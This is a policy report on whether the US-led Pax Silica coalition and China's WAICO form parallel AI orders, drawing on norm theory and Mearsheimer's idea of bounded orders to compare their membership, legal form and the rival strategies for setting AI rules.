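# International Norms for Artificial Intelligence and the Prospect of Two Parallel Global Orders

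## What would count as two parallel AI orders

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since late 2025 each has been gathering other states around its own AI supply chains and institutions. The American grouping is Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition formed in December 2025, and the Chinese one is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which opened in Shanghai in July 2026. Could these groupings become separate global orders, and if so, what rules on AI safety and security could states on both sides still agree on? Other governments had to start answering these questions in the autumn of 2026. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, the US State Department declared that countries cannot be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while taking a substantive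 part in rival initiatives. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that on 19 November, hours before talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Yet the two governments were also cooperating, as Trump and Xi had agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

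### Norms, treaties and technical standards

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Most scholars accept the definition in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Finnemore and Sikkink add that a quality of "oughtness" sets norms apart from other rules. A state that breaks a norm meets disapproval, while one that follows it earns praise or, if everyone takes the norm for granted, no reaction.

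A norm can exist while a powerful state is breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in governments' justifications and treat conduct as a separate matter. Their example is the United States, which kept land mines in South Korea in the 1990s but went to some trouble to explain why, as it would not have needed to do without a norm against mines. Norms can also be regional, so two blocs of states could hold different norms about the same technology.

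On their account, norms form and spread in three stages. In the first, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. If enough states come round, a cascade follows, in which states adopt the norm without much pressure at home because their leaders want legitimacy, want to fit in, or want others to think well of them. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Few now debate whether women should vote, though that norm spread slowly at first. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty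 years.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put a norm's tipping point at roughly a third of all states, but they think some states are critical, meaning that their absence would compromise the norm's purpose. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997. France and Britain, which both produced mines, joined them in the middle of that year, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 states accepted the Ottawa treaty that December. The norm spread even though the United States refused to accept the treaty. Margarita Petrova, who studied the mine ban and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, goes further, arguing that new norms can take off because great powers oppose them.

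AI is probably a harder case. Many countries made and laid mines, so a ban without the United States still achieved much of its purpose. A rule about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, would fail to cover most of the models it was meant for if the American and Chinese governments both rejected it. Both are therefore critical states for such a rule, and support from many other countries cannot replace theirs.

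A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. Many treaties put a norm into words, which settles what counts as a violation and lets states coordinate their response. Finnemore and Sikkink credit the rules on chemical and biological weapons with making possible the sanctions and inspections imposed on Iraq after the Gulf War. But the suffrage norm cascaded before any international body had written it down, and a treaty that its signatories ignore does not establish much of a norm.

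A technical standard is a specification for how to build, test or connect products. Firms follow it because buyers ask for it or because equipment will not otherwise work together, and a firm that departs from it loses sales before it loses reputation. Rivals who could never sign a treaty may still accept a standard. Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope for now that the two countries will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He does consider a new standard-setting body, modelled on the boards that govern global finance, realistic in the near term.

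### International orders and bounded orders

An international order is a lasting set of institutions and rules that governs dealings among its member states. Much of the vocabulary for discussing rival orders comes from *Bound to Fail*, by the University of Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer (2019). Mearsheimer is a realist, meaning that he explains relations between states chiefly by their competition for power and security. In his account, great powers write an order's rules to suit themselves, and no institution can force a great power to obey when it believes that doing so is against its national interest. An order in this sense need not be peaceful.

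An order is international only if it includes all the great powers. A bounded order leaves out at least one of them and usually has a single great power at its centre. An AI organisation with a hundred and fifty members would still be bounded if the United States or China did not join.

Orders also differ in how much they affect their members. A thick order has institutions strong enough to change what states do in both economic and military affairs. A thin order affects only one of those fields, or both weakly. *The Rise & Fall of the Liberal International Order* (Mearsheimer 2018), a conference draft of the same argument, uses other labels but describes the Cold War in much the same way, as a weak order that spanned the world and two strong bounded orders, one American-led and one Soviet-led.

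Mearsheimer expects that pattern to return because of how power is distributed. A state far more powerful than all the others is free to spread its ideology through the institutions it builds, as the United States did after the Cold War. Where there are two or more great powers, they have to compete for security, and each wants its own institutions to do so. But they also trade with each other, diseases spread between them, and they share an interest in limiting the spread of some weapons, so they need a few common rules. With China rising and Russia recovering, he therefore predicted three orders: a thin international order to manage the world economy, and US-led and Chinese-led bounded orders through which the two powers would compete for security.

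AI does not fit neatly into this division. Chips and data centres are traded goods, which would put them under the common order, but they are also military assets, which would put them under the bounded ones. Their place depends largely on how governments classify them, and the State Department's talk of trusted partners suggests that the Trump administration leans towards treating them as a security matter. Mearsheimer seems to have become more pessimistic about the common order. According to India's World, he now argues that institutions that include all three great powers are becoming harder to operate effectively, while China and the United States develop competing bounded orders.

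Two further terms build on Mearsheimer's. Parallel orders are two or more bounded orders that exist side by side, each with its own technology, rules and members. A thin common order is a small set of rules that rival orders share, covering only what both need. It can be much smaller than the thin international order Mearsheimer had in mind because it does not have to manage the world economy.

Some scholars doubt that "order" is a useful concept at all. *A Flawed Framework* (2019), an article in *International Security* by Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that on the usual definition almost any international situation counts as an order, including hegemony or a balance of power between enemies, so long as its members accept the norm of sovereignty. Glaser's main target is the liberal international order, the alliances, trade rules and institutions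 that the United States took the lead in building after 1945. His most damaging complaint is that the concept covers how members treat one another but sheds little light on how they deal with states outside. Since neither China nor Russia was ever fully a member, it leaves out the largest questions of peace and cooperation. Glaser would answer those questions with older concepts, such as how much power each side has, what it wants, and what it knows about the other.

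The complaint about looking inward also applies to AI. Calling Pax Silica and WAICO two orders would not help predict whether Washington and Beijing will warn each other about an AI agent that has slipped out of control. That depends on what the two governments stand to gain or lose, which needs separate study. The complaint about emptiness is easier to answer. It applies to a label that fits everything, and it mostly stops applying once the label has conditions that a pair of blocs can fail to meet.

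### The AI stack

Any such conditions have to deal with technology. AI depends on a set of layers, which people in the field call the AI stack, and a state can have some of them and lack others.

Minerals and energy lie at the bottom. Chip supply chains, for instance, rely on Chinese plants to process gallium. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a Hong Kong editorial, cites International Energy Agency data in which China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Chips come next, such as the advanced memory in which South Korean firms lead. They go into data centres, like those of the "data centre valley" that Kazakhstan plans under a deal worth up to 10 billion dollars, whose parties include the American chip company Nvidia.

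Data centres run trained systems called models, of which OpenAI's GPT series is the best known. OpenAI sells access to its leading models but keeps their parameters (the numbers that training produces) private. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. People use models through applications, and most reach OpenAI's models through ChatGPT. Technical standards apply to all of this. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses.

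Some versions of the stack are longer, such as the one in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026), which runs from critical minerals to legal norms. Leaving law out lets us ask whether the technology has split without prejudging whether the rules have.

The layers should also be assessed separately because some may split more cleanly than others. In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, the economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026) argues that policy can wall off hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for a clean break. If she is right, AI could split at one layer and not at another, and a state could depend on one side for its chips and on the other for its models.

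### A four-part test

Two AI orders are parallel to the degree that they meet four conditions. The test is original to this report, though the idea of considering membership comes from Mearsheimer.

1. Separate technology. Each side can build and run AI without the other's supplies, layer by layer. A bloc that needs its rival's gallium, or whose companies build on its rival's open-weight models, falls short at that layer.
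2. Separate rules and institutions. Each side has bodies of its own that write rules, and its members follow them. Where both sides take a standard from the same committee, they still share that much of an order.
3. Mostly exclusive membership. Few states belong to both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and about three weeks later became a founding member of WAICO. One state like that proves little, but a few dozen would prove a lot.
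4. Staying power. The arrangement outlasts the leaders who made it and at least one serious quarrel among its members. Binding commitments, budgets and permanent staff are early signs. Pax Silica, as The Standard points out, rests on a non-binding political declaration.

There are four conditions because some can be met without the others. Separate technology under common rules is ordinary commercial rivalry. Rival institutions with many of the same members form what scholars call a regime complex, in which several institutions deal with one issue and none is in charge of the others. Blocs that dissolve after an election do not count as parallel orders, however exclusive they were.

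The test has no fixed threshold, and a pair of blocs may score high on rules and low on membership. Durability is the hardest condition to judge because, in early December 2026, Pax Silica is about a year old and WAICO is less than five months old. For now, observers can judge it only by how firmly the founders have built each one.

The Standard likens the two groupings to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and the Cold War blocs do meet the conditions about as well as any real case could. The West and the communist countries traded little with each other and armed themselves from their own factories. Each side had its own institutions, including the two alliances and, in the East, the trade body Comecon. No state belonged to both alliances, but Romania, a Warsaw Pact member, joined the International Monetary Fund in 1972, and cases like that are why the third condition says "mostly". The Warsaw Pact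 lasted from 1955 to 1991, and NATO still exists. Even so, Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties with each other, so even two highly parallel orders can have a thin common order between them.

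## The view that two AI orders are already forming

Pax Silica and WAICO appeared about seven months apart. Some observers conclude that AI has begun to divide into two orders, because the United States and China each have a coalition, a founding text and something to offer the states that join. The fullest statement of this view is Yilun Zhang's *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for China-America Studies. Zhang starts with the American company Anthropic's accusation in early summer that several Chinese firms had engaged in distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. Engineers, including American ones, had long used the technique, but governments now saw AI as a strategic technology. Once they do, they treat who may use a model, train on it or work with its developers as a matter of national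 security rather than one for the market.

On this account, American policy starts from security, so it organises cooperation through trusted networks and decides who may take part. Chinese policy starts from development and stresses spreading the technology and training people in poorer countries. Zhang sees this as a basic disagreement about how states should cooperate, and fears that AI governance will turn into "competing international systems".

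Others describe the same division in less theoretical terms. The Indian news agency IANS wrote in August that the rivalry "risks creating parallel digital worlds". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* attributes to China "ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". Capacity's *President Xi calls for AI cooperation* cites a Reuters report that Chinese state media accuse the United States of trying to create an "AI Iron Curtain". Most of these writers warn of a split but do not claim that it is complete. China's government rejects the idea of blocs. When reporters asked about an American-led pact in November, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "forming exclusive groupings", as Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*.

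### Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025. The name joins the Latin word for peace to silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips (Korea Times, 2025). The declaration's architect is Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and consists almost entirely of intentions. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage", "believe" and "seek". Their firmest promises are that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and that they "intend" to strengthen economic and national security cooperation, which includes screening investment and taking "complementary actions as appropriate" against what they call non-market policies. They also want to build trusted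 networks of cables and data centres, and they see a need to help enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology. They agreed no secretariat, voting procedure or penalty for a government that does nothing. Ng (2025) calls the declaration non-binding in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. A signatory that ignored the declaration would break no law, though it might still break a norm on Finnemore and Sikkink's account.

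The coverage is much more ambitious than the commitments. Signatories encourage partnerships in energy, minerals refining, advanced manufacturing, chips, transport, networks, frontier models and software. A later paragraph adds data centres, which leaves technical standards as the only layer of the AI stack not covered. Many people at first took the project for a chip alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Indian newspapers stressed semiconductors and that others called the grouping a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints, while the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than chips.

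The declaration does not mention China, but it does mention overcapacity, dumping and non-market practices, which are standing American complaints about the Chinese economy. The most useful wording for those who think an order is forming is in the last sentence, where the signatories themselves say that they want to "build an economic security order".

The coalition grew quickly. Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and India signed in February. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the EU as initially a guest, along with Taiwan, Canada and the OECD, and describes the project as drawing "a political and material perimeter". The European Commission signed for the EU in June, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The State Department held a summit in Washington that week and then published a list with ten new signatories,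 according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). By August, ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) put the total at 25. IANS gives 24, and Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Most of the difference probably comes from how each source treats Taiwan, which IANS lists as an observer.

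On 15 November 2026 ten of the signatories went further, in the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect sensitive technology together with critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They define sensitive technology as technology that would give "hostile actors" who acquired it a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The State Department has proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration adopted in September, but according to Tseng a footnote records that some signers call the technology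 artificial intelligence.

These ten look more like a bounded order than the whole coalition does. They share an idea of an adversary and have the beginnings of a committee structure. But they are fewer than half of the signatories, and none is an EU member.

The benefits of joining are less clear. Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which governments sign the common declaration and then make separate deals with Washington. The projects so far include a training scheme with Stanford University, a planned industrial park in the Philippines, and a fund meant to draw on SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the Emirates. A pilot in Panama would modernise ports and customs, and the resulting tracking data could help governments enforce export controls. Bean supports the initiative but finds "few tangible outcomes to date" and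 no clear announcements of partnerships with private firms. He wants to see concrete investments by its first anniversary, which falls this month.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit the United States offered governments a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (the AI Opportunity Statement). Thirty-five countries signed it, ten more than had signed the Declaration by August. The Declaration concerns what its signatories build, buy and protect together. The Statement also deals with supply chains, but it adds domestic AI regulation.

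Its signatories set three priorities, and its text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". They "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which firms can test and deploy AI. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to other countries. They also want private capital to lead, with cross-border venture funding and support for both open and closed models.

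The regulatory language began as a bilateral text. When India joined Pax Silica in February, it and the United States signed an addendum to the Declaration. The passage of the addendum that Helberg summarised in Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation* closely matches the June wording. The United States thus agreed the language with one partner before inviting others to sign it. Finnemore and Sikkink would call this norm entrepreneurship, here for a norm against heavy regulation.

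The signatures may not mean much. The phrases "aim to" and "plan to" create no obligations, and few governments would say they oppose innovation, so a country with strict AI laws could sign without repealing any of them. The 35 signatories are also fewer than a fifth of the world's states, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively place the tipping point for a norm. Still, the Statement is the nearest thing the American side has to a common position on how governments should treat AI itself.

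### WAICO

China chose to establish WAICO by treaty, which its foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of 28 other countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the organisation is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote "international cooperation and global governance on artificial intelligence".

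Anna Sytnik's Kommersant column *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intelligent Majority", 2026) sets out the terms of the agreement, which the Russian foreign ministry has published. Any state may join. The permanent organs are a council, where each member has one vote, and a secretariat. Members are supposed to decide by consensus, but if they cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough. The organisation deals only with civilian uses of AI. Members settle disputes by consulting each other, and none can force another into arbitration.

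These rules do not give China formal control. If all 38 states that had signed by August became members and voted, a two-thirds majority would be 26, and China's one vote could neither pass nor block a proposal. Sytnik, a member of an expert council on Russia's role in BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, thinks China's influence would come earlier, when proposals are drafted. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, so it keeps the treaty and receives other states' notices of ratification. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and staff the secretariat, but the agreement sets no fixed rotation. It also creates no permanent body of independent scientists, although the organisation is meant to help align AI rules and technical standards.

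Money could matter as much as staff. Members pay annual contributions, and WAICO can also earn income from joint projects and, with the council's approval, accept voluntary funds from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik points out that the agreement doesn't cap any one donor's share, require a public register of donations or set a procedure for conflicts of interest. A single company could in principle finance most of a programme that produced standards for its own products.

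WAICO's members come largely from outside the American alliance system. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Five more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No G7 or EU country has joined. China's partners are divided. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Sytnik notes that BRICS leaders welcomed Shanghai's annual AI conference in their Delhi declaration in September but did not mention WAICO.

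The day after the signing, Xi Jinping announced what China would contribute. In Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. China will also develop centres for applying AI with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS, and will let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather warning system. This help is modest, since the training comes to about a thousand places a year for the whole developing world.

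Xi also did not limit any of these offers to WAICO's members. India and the Emirates have signed Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO, but a BRICS centre would presumably be open to both because they belong to BRICS. China may hope that its generosity will attract members, but benefits that outsiders also receive give countries no reason to choose a side.

WAICO is still being set up. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. According to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, the same day as the agreement itself. Many other signatories have yet to ratify it. Delegates have held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran asked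 for a department of AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also wanted action against the military use of AI, which the agreement's civilian scope seems to exclude.

### The two compared

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Secure AI supply chains among trusted partners and reduce dependence on others | Promote cooperation on AI and its governance, widen access and narrow the digital divide |
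| Layers covered | Minerals, energy, chips, data centres, networks, models and applications | Applications and technical standards, along with training; civilian uses only |
| Entry conditions | None in the text, which speaks only of "trusted partners"; Washington has drafted a warning that states joining the rival Chinese system could be excluded | Open to any state; no bar on joining other groupings |
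| Legal form | Non-binding declaration that creates no organs | Treaty that states ratify, with a council, a secretariat and annual contributions |

China's WAICO is legally much stronger than Pax Silica. Pax Silica probably has more material power, because its signatories include the countries that design and make most of the advanced chips. The United States can withhold those chips, so a government that wants them has reason to heed Washington whether or not it has signed anything binding. Supporters of the two-orders view can cite both strengths.

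### Do they govern the same thing?

The main objection to this view is that the two groupings have different purposes. Pax Silica deals with AI supply chains, while WAICO aims to help countries use AI and, eventually, to work on standards for it. A government could carry out everything in both founding texts without contradicting itself, and Sytnik says that Kazakhstan, which has signed both, breaks no formal rule. Rival rule-books would have to conflict, for example by requiring AI systems to pass incompatible tests before they can be sold. So far the groupings have published only their aims and, in WAICO's case, a procedure for making decisions.

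*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that rules about AI spread with the technology, so whoever supplies one layer, such as data-centre equipment, gains influence over the others, including regulation. The paper appeared two months before WAICO's founding. By its figures, Chinese firms have invested or won contracts worth more than 22 billion dollars in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A government that has Huawei equipment in its data centres and Chinese consultants in the relevant ministry may adopt Chinese-style regulation because it is convenient. Chinese models would then comply from the first day, while American firms would have to build a separate version, leave the market or censor their products.

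The Chinese standard TC260-003 shows how a rule can become part of a product. It requires developers to sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and to reject the source if more than five per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that covers material the Communist Party finds politically inconvenient. Wong and Fedasiuk report that a Chinese open-weight model's answers reflect the political content of the approved data even after researchers download the model and remove its basic filters. A country that builds its public services on such a model therefore adopts some of China's rules about speech, even if its parliament has never discussed them.

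Pax Silica could work the same way in the other direction. Its signatories talk of exporting a common stack and helping to enforce one another's technology rules. On the day of the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department issued what is in effect an AI rule, meant to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The groupings are also taking up each other's subjects. The American side now has the AI Opportunity Statement and a proposed working group on AI security, while Iran used WAICO's first summit to ask for affordable access to computing power and models, which are in the layers that Pax Silica was set up to secure.

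The reply shows that the division of labour may not last, but it is weaker evidence that rival rule-books exist today. Wong and Fedasiuk advocate a more active American policy, and their central claim is a conjecture about what governments "may be more likely" to do. Their closest example of a rival rule-book is China's announcement of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and they concede that Chinese engagement may so far have been "more performative than substantive". The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* makes the related argument that Waico needs no formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. That may well be right, but such influence does not depend on membership. If a model carries its maker's rules, those rules reach every country where people download it, and Wong and Fedasiuk worry about this in Silicon Valley as well as the developing world.

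## The view that one country's AI will set the rules

If rules travel with technology, as Wong and Fedasiuk argue, the membership lists of Pax Silica and WAICO may matter less than whose chips and models the world ends up using. Some people in government and industry go further and expect one country's AI to become the default almost everywhere, which would make two orders only a stage on the way to one. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that this assumption underlies the second Trump administration's policy. If the winner of an AI race will dominate the world, he reasons, separate American and Chinese ecosystems are temporary and only the final outcome matters. In his account, the Biden administration thought a country could lead the race but might never finally win it, and Xi's talk of winning "advantages" in AI is closer to Biden's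 position than to Trump's.

In Mearsheimer's terms, people who expect a single winner think AI could put one state far enough ahead of the others to spread its own order.

### The American plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its main claim is in the introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted with staff comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025): "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The introduction gives no reason for this and moves straight to the space race, which it says America won. The space race is a poor precedent for the winner setting the rules, because Washington and Moscow negotiated the basic rules for space, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, two years before the first Moon landing.

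The diplomacy chapter of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, says that the United States should export its whole AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", because they will otherwise turn to its rivals. Under the Plan, diplomats are to promote pro-innovation approaches in bodies such as the UN and the International Telecommunication Union, and to counter Chinese influence there. If allies sell adversaries what American firms may not, the Plan says Washington should consider using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

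The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program, puts the plan into practice. Consortia of companies apply to sell packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications abroad. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) reports that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies. William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, said it was meant to help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure uses "American technology, standards, and values". The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that industry submitted 78 applications and that the department selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies, on 16 November 2026. American commercial diplomats will offer the consortia's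 packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) lists the sellers' benefits as faster export-control reviews, priority referrals for federal financing and government help in dealing with other governments.

None of the 33 has won a contract by being selected. In June, before the department had chosen anyone, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* to use the programme as economic statecraft, not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, a business software company whose consortium is on the list, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so if it signs up another, it will be hard to know whether it would have done so without the programme. Since 30 November companies have also been able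 to apply for help with a single deal, offering only the layers that the buyer wants. That probably makes the programme easier to use, but a country that buys one American layer can still get the others elsewhere.

Trump's November speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen was the bluntest rejection of writing AI rules through international bodies. He opposed "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle SI", his term for superintelligence, and added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But he also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its "bad elements" needed careful management, without saying who should manage them. The same day, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects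 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, according to China's record of their meeting, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though it describes no mechanism. So he seems to object to global regulation but not to every agreement with Beijing.

### From market share to rules

Helberg, the official behind Pax Silica, said at a Hudson Institute event in January 2026 that the American strategy requires making the best technology, winning enough of the market that "American-led systems are the global default", and securing the country's supply chains. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI whom Werbach quotes, has the simpler goal of "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world". Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, so this amounts to maximizing the American share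 of all AI use.

In this view, market share leads to rules through habit. Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and their code needs extra work to run on a Huawei chip. Each new user makes CUDA more useful to the next, because it has more tools and more engineers know it. Other manufacturers then copy what most people use, and standards committees often approve it. The seller can also attach conditions. The Action Plan, for instance, calls for export deals to meet security requirements approved by Washington. Marina Yue Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney observes in The Diplomat (2025) that rules spread through procurement clauses, standards bodies and cloud services, often faster than through treaties.

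Habits can plausibly turn into technical standards, and this has happened before. In the 1980s many governments, including the American one, backed an internationally negotiated set of networking standards called OSI, but the internet protocols from American military research spread faster and replaced it. This did not let the United States decide what other governments would allow online. China uses the same protocols and censors what passes over them. The European Union has no search engine or social network to rival the American ones, yet since 2018 American companies have had to follow its data protection law when they serve people in Europe. They comply because they want European customers, which suggests that a large market can give rule-making power to the buyer as well as the seller.

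In an older case, the market leader lost even on a technical question. In the early 1900s the Marconi company dominated wireless telegraphy and generally refused to let its stations exchange messages with ships that carried rival equipment. In 1906 governments meeting in Berlin agreed on a convention that required coastal stations to accept messages whatever system a ship used. A few cases cannot settle the matter, but in these a technology lead gave much more influence over how products connect than over what people may do with them, and most AI safety rules are about the latter.

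The American version would work only if the United States led in a layer that buyers can't easily replace, and kept that lead until switching had become expensive. Chips come closest to meeting these conditions. Helberg put the Pax Silica countries' share of world semiconductor manufacturing capacity at roughly 76 per cent. Models are much easier to replace, since a developer can often switch an application to a different supplier. Caleb Withers wrote in CNAS's annotated Plan in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capabilities and usage.

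Pressure on customers may also shorten the lead. Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS commentators, sees a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. Recent policy gives them more reason to worry. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* (a Chinese report on the export drive) notes that while the Commerce Department promoted its 33 packages, it was also extending licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

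### A coalition of democracies that stays ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead proposed an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and keep adversaries from getting chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, found the idea of making the West "stronger and scarier than its enemies" almost convincing.

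On this view, rule-making power comes from a bargain between a strong side and a weak one, so sales matter much less than they do to Krishnan. The two views lead to opposite advice about chips for China. Werbach thinks the Trump administration cares more about spreading American technology, even when Chinese firms use it. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume limited sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Anthropic, Amodei's company, wants to withhold the chips. Testifying to the US Senate on its behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

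Amodei still supported the coalition in mid-2026. In a May paper on what 2028 could look like, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still frames cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies with export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The essay also discusses regulation at length. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) describes its proposal that independent assessors test the most powerful models and that governments be able to block or reverse the release of any model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research.

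This strategy needs a much larger lead than Krishnan's does. A coalition that is a few months ahead may sell more, but it can hardly persuade a great power to stop competing. Anthropic's own evidence shows how hard it is to turn more computing power into a lead that large. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate in the May paper that Huawei's total computing capacity will reach only four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two per cent in 2027. Yet Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier. Anthropic blames chip smuggling and Chinese use of American computing power in foreign data centres, among other things, and says that better enforcement would widen the gap. It may be right, but the estimate compares two chipmakers, and it overstates the gap in computing power between the two countries because Chinese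 laboratories also train on Nvidia chips.

The United States has tried to bargain from an even stronger position. It was the only country with nuclear weapons when it proposed, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, to put atomic energy under an international authority and then give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had the weapons. The two countries had reached no agreement by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb and ended the four-year American monopoly. Amodei could reply that the United States offered a bargain without using its monopoly as pressure, or that advanced AI will be worth far more than a small stock of bombs. The second reply depends on how powerful AI becomes, which nobody can yet measure.

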